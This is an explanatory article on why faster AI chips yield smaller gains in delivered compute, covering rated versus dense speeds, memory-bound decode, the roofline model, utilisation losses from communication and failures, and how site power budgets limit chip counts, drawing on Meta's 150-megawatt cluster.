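# From Faster AI Chips to More AI Computing: When Power, Cost or Supply Sets the Limit

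## The quantities that link a chip's speed to delivered compute

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the large volume of simple arithmetic that AI models require. The best-known families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres to train new models and answer users' requests.

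Each generation of AI chips is faster than the last, but doubling a chip's speed usually doesn't double the work a data center completes. That total also depends on how many chips the owner can buy and power, and on how much of their speed the workload can use.

### Operations, tokens and rated speed

An AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. To run the model, a chip multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the input and adds up the results. Each multiplication or addition is one operation. Language models take in and produce text as tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations per token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and only that fraction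 counts. Delivered compute, the useful AI work that a group of chips completes in a period, can be counted in operations or in tokens.

A chip's rated speed is the most operations per second it can perform according to its specification. The unit is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), and a convenient unit for current chips is the petaFLOP/s, which is a million billion FLOP/s. One chip has several rated speeds because its speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Epoch AI notes that halving the bits roughly doubles the speed.

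Specifications also mix "sparse" and "dense" figures. A sparse speed assumes that many of the numbers are zeros the chip can skip, while a dense speed does not. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100, its 2022 flagship, lists 3.96 petaFLOP/s for 8-bit numbers. That figure is sparse, and the University of Tübingen's *H100* page for users of its computing cluster notes that the dense value is half as large.

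Nvidia's Rubin GPU is now in full production. How much faster it is than an H100 depends on which row of the table you compare.

| Dense speeds and memory, per chip | H100 | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | 0.99 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 8-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | 1.98 | 17.5 | 8.8 |
| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 80 | 288 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 19.2 | 5.7 |

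To add up chips of different kinds, analysts often convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, divides each chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's. A Google TPUv7 is worth about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million of them are worth about 2.3 million. The same calculation gives 8.8 for one Rubin GPU. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it relies on on-paper specifications. The unit also leaves out the quantities in the last two rows of the table.

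Those two rows describe the chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and hold the model's weights and working data. Bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can read from this memory. For some AI work, bandwidth matters more than the rated speed.

### Training, prefill and decode

Training sets a model's weights by running huge amounts of text through it and correcting the weights step by step. Inference means running the finished model. For a language model, it has two stages: prefill, which processes the prompt, and decode, which generates the answer.

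Prefill and decode perform the same arithmetic on the same weights, but they place very different demands on the chip. In prefill, all the prompt's tokens are available at the start, so the chip can fetch each weight from memory once and apply it to every token. In decode, each new token depends on the one before, so the chip produces tokens one at a time and reads the weights again for each one (*Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention*, 2026). It also reads the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that prefill creates and that grows with each token of the answer.

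If each weight is stored in 8 bits, the model with 70 billion weights fills 70 gigabytes, which just fits on one H100. Reading all the weights once takes 21 milliseconds. For a 2,000-token prompt, prefill needs 280 trillion operations, which take 141 milliseconds at the dense rated speed, nearly seven times as long as reading the weights. This work is compute-bound, meaning that arithmetic limits its speed. Writing the next token needs only 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic, but the chip must again spend 21 milliseconds reading weights. It can therefore write at most 48 tokens per second for this one user, using about 0.3% of its rated speed. This work is memory-bound, so doubling the rated speed would barely make it faster.

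Operators reduce the problem by batching, which means decoding many users' answers together so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them. According to *InfiniLoRA* (2026), a single request can keep a prefill chip busy, but a decode chip needs tens to hundreds at once to make full use of its memory bandwidth. Memory capacity limits the batch size because each user's KV cache takes up space. In *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), Chung, Wu and colleagues ran a model with 32 billion weights on a single B200, an Nvidia chip from the generation between the H100 and Rubin. They could batch 512 ordinary conversations, but only 128 requests for long step-by-step reasoning.

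Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that training loads a chip much as prefill does, since both process whole sequences at once. But a large training run spreads over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, an account of a Meta data centre, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) sort the steps of such a run into compute-bound, memory-bound and communication-bound ones, and faster arithmetic shortens only the compute-bound steps.

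Chip designers have found arithmetic easier to speed up than memory. According to Ma and Patterson, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. People who judge a new chip by its rated speed will therefore tend to overestimate its speed in decode.

### Power and energy

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a chip consumes electricity. Energy, measured in watt-hours, is the total amount it consumes over time, so a chip that draws 700 watts for an hour uses 700 watt-hours.

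Every accelerator has a thermal design power (TDP), the manufacturer's rated maximum for sustained power draw. The H100's is 700 watts. An operator can set a lower maximum for each chip, called its power limit, as Meta's engineers did in the data centre that Ardestani and colleagues describe.

Below the ceiling, a chip's actual power draw depends on its workload. *RPU* (2026) reports that four H100s running a 70-billion-weight Llama model drew 90% of TDP in prefill and 34% in decode. The paper argues for a new chip specialised in decode, and its batch of 32 requests favours that argument, since Chung and colleagues found that power draw rises with batch size. Even so, decode clearly draws less power than prefill, because a chip that spends most of its time waiting for memory leaves much of its circuitry idle.

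Decode draws less power than prefill but generally uses more energy. In the *RPU* measurements, an H100 drew about 630 watts in prefill and 238 in decode, so decode uses more energy once it lasts over 2.6 times as long as prefill. It generally lasts far longer than that. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes prefill as a short burst at high power and decode as a long run of steps at lower power, and Chung and colleagues attribute most of a language model's energy use to decode.

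The distinction matters even more for a whole site, which can run out of power while energy stays cheap. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 running at full power for a year uses about $490 of electricity. Doubling that to cover cooling and everything else around the chip brings the bill to only about 3% of the chip's price at release, which was $34,000 by Epoch AI's figures. An owner would buy more electricity at that price, but the grid connection may not be able to carry it, and new supply takes years to build. Ardestani and colleagues observe that total US generating capacity grew by only 41 gigawatts from 2023 to 2024, while OpenAI alone has announced plans with its partners for tens of gigawatts of computing. They treat the electricity bill as secondary and count unused power as the greater expense because of the computing it could have supported.

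Energy per token still matters to such an operator, mainly because it determines how many tokens a limited power supply can produce, and much less because of the electricity bill. A joule is one watt for one second, so tokens per second per watt is the same quantity as tokens per joule. On the B200, Chung and colleagues measured 0.151 joules per token for conversation and 0.312 for reasoning, each at its largest batch. Every megawatt that reaches the chips therefore yields about 6.6 million tokens per second for conversation or 3.2 million for reasoning. If better software halved the joules per token, the same grid connection would serve twice the demand.

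### From the chip's watts to the site's

A data centre's site power budget is the most electrical power it may draw. Part of that is IT power, which feeds the servers, storage and network equipment. The rest goes to cooling and to power-conversion losses outside the racks. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total site power divided by IT power. At a PUE of 1.5, each watt of IT power brings another half watt of overhead. IEEE's *Power Usage Effectiveness* traces the measure to 2006 and to The Green Grid, an industry consortium that promoted it. SemiAnalysis' *Power usage effectiveness*, a glossary entry from a chip-research firm, puts the PUE of modern AI facilities near 1.1 and falling. Meta's planners allotted about 3 megawatts to each main switchboard, with 2.7 for IT equipment and 0.3 for cooling and other mechanical systems, which gives a PUE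 of about 1.11.

At a PUE of 1.1, about nine-tenths of a site's electricity goes to IT equipment. The accelerators receive a good deal less than that, because IT power also feeds the ordinary processors, network switches and fans around them. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI puts a site's total draw at roughly twice the summed TDP of its accelerators.

The useful figure for planning is all-in power per chip, which is site power divided by the number of chips. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2,500 watts per GPU. SemiAnalysis' *Tokens per megawatt* also compares chips by all-in power, because TDP covers only the accelerator.

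### The basic identity

Four factors give the delivered compute of any group of identical chips:

**delivered compute = number of chips × rated speed × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the share of rated speed that goes into useful work, averaged over the period. It is always below one, because chips spend some time waiting for memory, other chips or new work. The rated speed and the utilisation must refer to the same number format, and both should be based on dense calculations.

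A faster chip has a higher rated speed by definition, but it usually also changes the number of chips a site can hold and their utilisation, which is why the gain in delivered compute is often smaller than expected. For example, a hypothetical site with a power budget of 1 megawatt holds 1,000 chips, each with a rated speed of 1 petaFLOP/s and an all-in power of 1,000 watts, and runs them at 40% utilisation. The owner replaces them with a chip that is twice as fast but needs 1,600 watts all-in, so only 625 fit within the budget. The new chip's memory is faster, but less than twice as fast, so utilisation falls to 35%.

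| | Old chip | New chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1,000 | 625 | 0.625 |
| Rated speed (petaFLOP/s) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 35% | 0.875 |
| Time | 1 day | 1 day | 1 |
| Delivered compute (operations) | 3.46 × 10²² | 3.78 × 10²² | 1.09 |

Doubling the rated speed has increased compute by 9%. If the site had had spare power, the owner could have replaced the chips one for one and gained 75%.

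Real upgrades have done better than this, but they also reduce the number of chips. Ardestani and colleagues projected that, in a 150-megawatt data centre, Nvidia's GB200 would do 2.4 times as much training work per chip as the H100. The site would hold 86,000 chips instead of 108,000, so its total training work would increase by a factor of 1.9.

The third factor is the hardest to predict because it can rise or fall. It falls when chips get faster but the equipment around them does not. Chung and colleagues observed a GPU sitting idle while ordinary processors prepared video for a model, and a faster GPU would have been idle for more of the time. The factor can rise if a new generation improves memory and the links between chips more than it improves arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through long tasks in many steps,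 grew 4.6-fold in a year while total 8-bit rated speed grew 2.6-fold. The 4.6 is an estimate based on an index of hardware performance and sales data, not a count of tokens served, but it suggests that newer chips deliver well over one and a half times as much of this work per rated operation as older ones.

In the invented example, power limited the number of chips. Money can limit it instead, and so can supply, when manufacturers cannot deliver all the chips a buyer is ready to pay for. The remaining limit is demand, since an operator whose chips already handle every customer request gains nothing by adding more. Utilisation would fall as fast as the number of chips rose.

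## How much of a chip's rated speed reaches useful work

Large training runs often use only 20% to 40% of their chips' rated speed for useful work, and text generation usually uses less. Memory limits slow each chip, communication between chips slows the group, and failures and idle hours reduce how much work the group completes in a month.

### The roofline model

The roofline model estimates the first of these losses from two lines of a chip's specification. It puts an upper limit on the speed of any piece of work:

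**attainable speed = rated speed or (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth), whichever is smaller**

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. When intensity is low, the processor finishes its arithmetic before the next data arrive, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. Speed rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's rated speed, then stays there.

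The lines meet where the intensity equals the rated speed divided by the bandwidth. At 8 bits, this threshold is about 910 operations per byte for a Rubin GPU (17.5 petaFLOP/s divided by 19.2 terabytes per second) and about 590 for an H100. At 16 bits, Rubin's threshold is lower than the H100's, at about 210 compared with about 295. The order changes because, from the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit speed grew by more than bandwidth and 16-bit speed grew by less.

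Prefill usually exceeds these thresholds easily. With 8-bit weights and a 2,000-token prompt, the chip performs 4,000 operations for each byte of weights it reads. Decode performs two operations per byte for a single user, and each additional user in the batch adds two more. Rubin would therefore reach its threshold at about 455 users if it had only the weights to read.

It also has to read every user's KV cache, and users can't share those. The table applies the roofline formula to the model with 70 billion 8-bit weights on one Rubin GPU, assuming each user's cache fills 1 gigabyte. It leaves out the fairly small amount of arithmetic on the caches.

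| Users in the batch | Gigabytes read per token step | Operations per byte | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Share of rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 2 | 270 | 270 | 0.2% |
| 32 | 102 | 44 | 188 | 6,000 | 4.8% |
| 218 | 288 | 106 | 67 | 14,500 | 11.6% |

Serving 218 users at once instead of one multiplies the chip's total output by 54, but each user's text arrives at a quarter of the speed. At 218 users the memory is full, and the intensity is still far below the chip's threshold. More memory would not raise it to the threshold, because intensity levels off at 140 operations per byte however many users join. Shorter conversations would raise the intensity because their caches are smaller.

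Chung and colleagues measured the effect of batching. When DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, ran on eight B200s, its output was still rising in proportion to the batch size when memory ran out. The output of a much smaller coding model levelled off at a batch size of around 512 requests. Larger batches reduced the energy per token by a factor of three to five.

Real chips stay somewhat below the roofline even when memory supplies data fast enough. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons on Nvidia hardware. A GPU multiplies matrices in tiles of fixed size and pads the edges with zeros. This padding adds 2–3% to the arithmetic for large, well-shaped matrices and can add more than 50% for small ones. The rated speed also assumes the chip's highest clock frequency, but a GPU under heavy load often lowers its clock to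 stay within its power limit.

### Communication between chips

Chips that share a model must exchange results at every step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a tutorial, gives an overhead of 10–15% for exchanging weights and corrections in a training job on 64 GPUs.

Chips also lose time when engineers divide a model's layers among groups of chips and pass the data from group to group. The last group has nothing to do at the start of a step, and the first has nothing to do at the end. With four groups and 12 portions of data, for example, a forward pass takes 15 turns, and each group is idle for three of them, or 20% of the time. The tutorial gives a range of 15–25% for four groups. Dividing the data into more portions would reduce the idle time, but each portion would be smaller and might use the chips less efficiently.

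Training also slows when data has to travel farther between chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster in which a message takes 7 times as long to arrive between racks as within one, and 30 times as long between buildings. According to the tutorial, scattering a job at random across a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower. Because the chips wait for one another, a single underperforming GPU can slow an entire training job, as Nvidia notes in its guidance for operators.

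### Failures, restarts and idle hours

In most large training runs, one broken chip stops all the others. Engineers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state from which the run can restart. *MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting training times, divides a run into productive time, the initial start-up, checkpoint saving and recovery from failures. If recovery is the main loss, the productive share is easy to calculate:

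**productive share = 1 − (recovery time ÷ time between failures)**

A bigger cluster fails more often and takes longer to restart. Salpekar and colleagues report that a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95–97% of its time training. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and faulty high-bandwidth memory was the most common cause, at 23%. For 100,000 GPUs, they give a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of 10 minutes, which leaves 8 productive minutes out of 18, or 44%.

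Their remedy is to divide the cluster into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts while the others keep running. This reduces the stall to 3 minutes and raises the productive share to 80%.

The 44% figure depends heavily on the failure rate. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the smaller job's rate would produce a failure only every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, and even the old recovery method would keep 80% of the time productive. The failure rate per GPU can change from one job to the next. *FailBench* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,000 GPUs stopped more than 400 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. The later job had twice as many GPUs but failed only slightly more often.

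Chips also sit idle when nothing is broken. Jobs end before others are ready to start, and customers send fewer requests at night. Nvidia points out that many AI workloads need only a fraction of a GPU, so an operator who gives each workload a whole GPU leaves capacity unused.

Sometimes an entire site stops. In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that AI's rapid power swings were cracking gas turbines and wearing out batteries. Some sites were running only about 80% of the time, according to 董's summary in *AI数据中心用电新难题*. That figure comes from one unnamed person involved in financing data centres, so it is weak evidence about the typical site.

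These losses multiply. In the following example, the first and last shares are assumptions, and the others lie within the ranges above.

| Loss | Share kept | Share of rated speed left |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, padding and clock speed | 65% | 65% |
| Exchanging results | 87% | 57% |
| Waiting for other groups of chips | 80% | 45% |
| Failures and restarts | 96% | 43% |
| Hours without a job | 90% | 39% |

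The operator of this cluster could correctly report a utilisation of 45% averaged over training steps, 43% over the whole run, or 39% over the whole month. Only the 39% figure gives the correct delivered compute when the formula uses a full month of time.

### Measured utilisation

Published figures for training are usually model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the number of operations the model's arithmetic requires divided by the number its chips could have performed in the same time at their rated speed. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to run the model and four to calculate corrections to the weights. Attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others, adds more operations.

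*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives operation counts for training a model with about 7.5 billion weights, excluding its vocabulary tables. The weights require 45 billion operations per token, and attention adds 13 billion when the texts are 8,192 tokens long. A GPU with a dense rated speed of 2.5 petaFLOP/s could therefore train on at most 43,200 tokens per second. If it trains on 17,300, its model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is 40%.

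Many monitoring tools report "GPU utilisation", which is a different measure from MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) explains that GPU utilisation can stay high while MFU drops, because a GPU waiting for memory still counts as busy.

The tutorial recommends aiming for an MFU above 40%, and Pedersen and colleagues call 35–50% healthy. When they reviewed a group of Nvidia's internal clusters, however, training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks. That average covers only the workloads with a reported MFU, about a fifth of the total, and some of the reported figures were wrong. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software overcounted the model's operations and gave an MFU of 54%, while counters on the chips showed 26%.

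A recent large run came out close to Nvidia's average. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for pretraining, the main stage of training, once the run was steady, and 18% averaged over all the steps it executed. Beam uses only 23 billion of its 501 billion weights for each token. That saves a lot of arithmetic, but the chips must still store all the weights and send each token to the chips that hold the weights it uses, which probably explains part of the low figure. A low MFU doesn't always mean waste, because a model that needs fewer operations can cost less to train even if its chips run further below their rated speed.

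Training also includes more and more text generation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Reflection AI's model made over 100 million such attempts in four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs. Generating these attempts is decode work, so it has the same low utilisation.

Utilisation figures for inference are rarer. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems, calculates them in the same way as for training, but with two operations per weight instead of six. Energy measurements allow a rough estimate. In Chung and colleagues' measurements, a model with 32 billion weights used 0.151 joules per token on a B200, whose rated maximum is 1,000 watts. At that energy per token, the chip can't have produced more than about 6,600 tokens per second, which would use at most 19% of its dense 16-bit speed. For long reasoning, the same calculation gives at most 9%.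 Both estimates leave out the arithmetic for prompts and attention.

### Nvidia's 60% figure

Cawley's TechRadar article of 14 October 2026, *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*, attributes the figure in its title to Nvidia. *Increasing Compute Density Agentic and Physical Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides about an Nvidia data-centre design that the Texas grid operator posted in May, already gave 60–70%. Nvidia's blog post *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* says that cooling and rack-level losses "can mean" that only about 60% of grid electricity does useful AI work.

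According to Nvidia's page about MaxLPS, its software for managing a site's power, 20 megawatts out of 100 go to facility overhead and 10 to losses in the racks. Another 10 are lost to failures, restarts and checkpointing, which leaves 60 for AI.

Nvidia calls this budget "representative" and uses it to promote a product meant to recover some of the lost power. The overhead of 20 megawatts out of 100 implies a PUE of 1.25, which is on the high side, since SemiAnalysis puts modern AI sites near 1.1.

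The 60% is also a share of power, so it can't be used as a utilisation figure. A chip that spends most of its time waiting for memory still draws power, and all of that power counts towards the 60 megawatts. Utilisation averaged over a whole run already includes the loss from failures and restarts, so combining it with the 60% counts that loss twice unless the 10-megawatt deduction for it is removed first.

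### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a whole task when only part of it gets faster:

**speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)**

Here *p* is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a training step takes 100 milliseconds, with 60 spent on arithmetic and 40 on memory and communication. A new chip doubles the arithmetic speed and changes nothing else. The arithmetic now takes 30 milliseconds and the rest still takes 40, so the step takes 70 and runs 1.43 times faster. If the old chip's utilisation was 40%, the new chip's is 29%.

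Doubling the arithmetic speed again would cut the step to 55 milliseconds, a further speedup of only 1.27 times. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would leave the other 40 milliseconds, so the total speedup cannot exceed 2.5 times. If memory accounts for 30 of those 40 milliseconds, a more balanced chip with twice the original arithmetic speed and twice the memory bandwidth would also take 55 milliseconds, matching the chip with four times the arithmetic speed.

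The law assumes that the parts of a step run one after another. Engineers try to make them overlap, so that chips exchange one set of results while they compute the next. The step then takes as long as its longest part. If 60 milliseconds of arithmetic fully overlap with 50 milliseconds of communication, the step takes 60 milliseconds. Doubling the arithmetic speed cuts the arithmetic to 30 milliseconds, but the communication still takes 50, so the step speeds up by only 1.2 times.

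Failures depend on hours of operation, not the number of steps. A cluster that loses 5% of its time to restarts will therefore lose about 5% with faster chips too, provided the new chips fail at the same rate and restart as quickly. This loss reduces the total useful work but not the percentage gain from the upgrade.

### How the best chip changes with the workload

Chips lose speed in different places when they divide their silicon differently between arithmetic and memory. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), by Golden, Wu and colleagues, compared eight platforms running Meta's Llama models: three GPUs (Nvidia's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI300X), Google's TPUv5e, Intel's Gaudi, and chips from Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova.

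Cerebras and Groq keep a model's weights in SRAM, a very fast memory on the processor. Cerebras's CS-3, a single chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, reads its memory about 6,000 times as fast as an H100. By the specifications in the study, the CS-3's roofline threshold is only about 6 operations per byte, so even decode with a small batch can come close to its rated speed. But SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, so the CS-3 holds only 44 gigabytes and a Groq chip only 0.23 gigabytes. A Llama model with 70 billion weights needed between 2 and 576 chips, depending on the platform.

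The researchers measured the time per token for a small model of 8 billion weights, using a small batch. Cerebras needed 23% of the H100's time, Groq 30% and SambaNova 49%, although the Groq and SambaNova results came through the companies' online services. The researchers calculated the results for larger models and other batch sizes because some of their machines could not run those configurations.

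In these calculations, no platform was best in every case. With the 70-billion-weight model and texts of 128,000 tokens, Cerebras offered the best combination of response time and energy for small batches. As batches grew, SambaNova, the MI300X, the TPU and the H100 became better choices, and this happened at a smaller batch size in prefill than in decode. The crossover batch size also depended on the platform, the length of the text and the size of the model. With 405 billion weights, the H100 and the MI300X were already competitive with Cerebras at a batch size of one. Groq was among the best in decode only when the calculation ignored communication between its many chips.

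Golden and colleagues also measured how much power each platform draws when idle. The Nvidia and AMD GPUs drew 20% of their rated maximum, Gaudi 30%, SambaNova 40% and Cerebras 80%. Running at full power for half the day and idling for the rest therefore raises energy per token by 20% for an H100 and 80% for a Cerebras CS-3, compared with running at full power all day. They calculate that the CS-3 must be busy 34% of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s.

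The study includes no Nvidia chip newer than the H100, and its Gaudi is the first generation, so it is a poor guide to which chip to buy now. Fast on-chip memory helps most when batches are small, and its advantage shrinks when batches are large or the model has to spread over many chips. But this pattern follows from the roofline model, so it should hold for newer chips too.

### Checking a claimed speed-up

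Nvidia claims in its blog post that its GB300 system delivers up to 25 times the performance per watt of the H100's generation on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 10 times on Kimi K2.6. Even if both figures are correct, a particular buyer's gain could be very different. Five questions help to judge such a claim.

- Did both chips use the same precision? A new chip at 4 bits gets a head start in rated speed over an old one at 8, but the real gain from using fewer bits may be smaller or absent. When Chung and colleagues compared 8-bit with 16-bit versions of the same models, the 8-bit versions used more energy in all seven tests with batches of 8 to 16, and less in 11 of 12 tests with batches of 65 to 256.
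- Are the rated speeds sparse or dense? Nvidia lists 360 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits for a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs. That is the sparse figure, and the dense speed is half as high, or 2.5 petaFLOP/s per GPU.
- What was the batch size? In the Rubin example above, the same chip produces 270 or 14,500 tokens per second. A comparison at a batch size the buyer will never reach has little value.
- How long did each user wait? Chung and colleagues compared the B200 with the H100 at equal response times, and the B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 cases, with a median saving of 35%. Most of the notable exceptions came under the strictest time limits, where several H100s working together could beat fewer B200s.
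- Did both chips run current software? Nvidia reports that performance per watt on DeepSeek V4 improved by up to five times in a single month. Golden and colleagues found that switching off software optimisations made an H100 take up to 2.14 times as long per token. Setting a new chip's result beside an old chip's result from last year therefore credits the hardware with a year of programming, and a fair test runs both again.

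## Counting the chips that fit in a fixed power budget

A 150-megawatt data centre could power 214,000 H100s if each drew its thermal design power (TDP) of 700 watts and nothing else used electricity. In May 2026, Ardestani and colleagues put the actual number for Meta's 150-megawatt site at about 108,000. About half the power goes to other equipment that the chips need, so dividing a site's power by a chip's TDP greatly overestimates how many chips it can run.

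### From site power to chip count

A better estimate first removes everything that doesn't feed an AI server. Cooling and power-conversion losses come off the site's total, which leaves the IT power. Network switches, storage and ordinary servers come off that. The remainder feeds the racks, the cabinets that hold the accelerators:

**number of chips = power left for AI racks ÷ planned power per rack × chips per rack**

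Meta's site has 60 main switchboards that can each carry about 3 megawatts, for a total of about 180 megawatts. Meta traditionally allowed 2.5 megawatts per switchboard for IT equipment, which gives the 150 megawatts in its description of the site. For the GB200, the planners raised the allowance to 2.7 megawatts per switchboard. A GB200 has a TDP of 1,200 watts, but they planned to limit each one to 960 watts because that setting gave the site the most total compute.

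| Plan for GB200s at 960 watts | Megawatts left |
|---|---|
| Capacity of all 60 switchboards | 180 |
| After cooling and other mechanical systems | 162 |
| After the network and 10 megawatts for "region turn-up" | 135.8 |
| After storage and support servers (10%) and cooling racks (3%) | 118.1 |

Each rack holds 36 GPUs and has a power budget of 49.6 kilowatts. The 118.1 megawatts can therefore power about 2,380 racks, or 86,000 GPUs. Meta installed about 83,000, partly because its network switches have a limited number of ports.

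The cooling deduction has to cover the hottest days. For short periods in summer, Meta's cooling equipment can need more than the planned 0.3 megawatts per switchboard. The IT power budget also has to cover some cooling, because the building has no chilled-water supply and each GPU rack stands beside two racks that use air to cool its liquid. The site's PUE doesn't include the power for those two racks as overhead.

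### Components that don't peak together

The parts of a GB200 rack draw about 56 kilowatts in total. The GPUs and their memory use 34.6 kilowatts, the chips that link the GPUs use 9.4, the CPUs and their memory use 3.6, and the power supplies lose 2.2. Network cards, fans, drives and smaller parts use the rest.

That total already assumes typical use for most parts. The planners counted GPUs at 100% of their power limit, network cards at 80–90% and drives at 60%. They then subtracted roughly another tenth, because the parts rarely all peak at once, and arrived at about 49 kilowatts. If every part drew its maximum, the rack would need 72 kilowatts and the site would hold only 59,000 GPUs. Adding up maximum ratings therefore underestimates how many chips fit, while dividing the power budget by TDP overestimates it.

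Operators can check the discount once the racks are running, provided their power readings are accurate. Meta's engineers compared the meters built into the racks' power supplies with an oscilloscope and with upstream sensors, and found that the built-in meters read too high. Taking the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, instead of the maximum, made them agree with the sensors. An operator who relied on the maximum would leave available power unused.

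### Why 2.4 times the performance gives 1.9 times the compute

Ardestani and colleagues compare three ways to fill the same site.

| | H100 at 700 W | GB200 at 960 W | GB200 at 1,200 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the plan | 108,000 | 86,000 | 74,000 |
| All-in power per chip, from 150 MW of IT power (kW) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| All-in power per chip, from 180 MW of site power (kW) | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
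| Training performance per chip | 1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Training performance of the site | 1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The site gains less than each chip does because a GB200 at 960 watts takes 1.26 times the all-in power of an H100, so fewer fit in the same power budget. Dividing the chip's 2.4-fold gain by 1.26 gives a 1.9-fold gain for the site. At 1,200 watts, each GB200 is slightly faster but takes 1.46 times the H100's all-in power, so the site's gain drops to 1.7-fold.

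The comparison slightly favours the GB200. Its chip counts are based on the raised allowance of 2.7 megawatts per switchboard, while the H100's count of 108,000 is based on the old 2.5. With the same 8% increase in power, the site would hold about 116,000 H100s, and the GB200's advantage would shrink from 1.9 times to 1.8. The performance figures are also projections for pretraining, and a site that mostly serves users could see a different gain.

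### Power that can't reach a chip

Inside the site, electricity flows from each main switchboard to smaller switchboards, then to power panels of up to 197.5 kilowatts, and finally to the racks. Every device along the way has its own limit, so one part of the building can run out of power while another still has some free. *Online Rack Placement in Large-Scale Data Centers* (2025) gives an example with invented numbers. Two rows of racks each have 40 watts free, so neither can take a new rack that needs 80, even though the data centre has enough power in total.

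Engineers call such unusable capacity stranded power. At Meta's site, the average main switchboard had about 160 kilowatts to spare after the racks were in place. Across 60 switchboards, that adds up to 9.6 megawatts, which could power about 5,000 more GB200s if it were all in one place. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that uneven placement strands 5–10% of the power.

Spare power varies because GPU, network, storage and cooling racks draw different amounts, and each switchboard feeds a different mix. More than half of Meta's switchboards had at least 160 kilowatts free, but 13% had less than 50. The switchboards with little spare power matter most when one training job fills the site. The job's GPUs wait for one another, so raising the power limit helps only if every GPU gets the increase, and the fullest switchboard limits the size of that increase. Meta can relieve that switchboard by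 moving some support racks, but moving GPU racks would mean laying the optical fibre again.

Operators can recover some unused power through oversubscription, connecting more equipment than the supply could feed if everything ran at its maximum. This works when machines peak at different times, but operators need a way to reduce demand when too many peak together. Circuit breakers allow some time for this. One of Meta's panels can carry a 10% overload for 17 minutes, but a 40% overload trips it within a minute. Meta's control software starts lowering GPU power limits when a device reaches 97% of its capacity.

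Results from ordinary cloud servers give an idea of the gain. *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026) reports that Google gained 9–25% because, whenever power ran short, it slowed work that no user was waiting for. Microsoft's Azure raised its safe level of oversubscription from about 6% to 12% by predicting which customers' machines could tolerate a slowdown.

Small margins multiply when an operator oversubscribes at several levels. *nvPAX* (2026) uses power readings from more than 12,000 H100s to simulate a data centre. Each rack, each hall and the site as a whole can carry only about 85% of the capacity below it, so the GPUs' combined maximum is 1.63 times what the site can supply. The simulation includes this shortage to test the paper's power-allocation software, and doesn't show that a real site could safely oversubscribe by that much.

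How far a site can oversubscribe its power depends on its workload. *Lit Silicon* (2025) describes the room for oversubscription as abundant in inference and smaller in training, which uses nearly all the power allocated to it. Decode leaves the most room because it draws little power.

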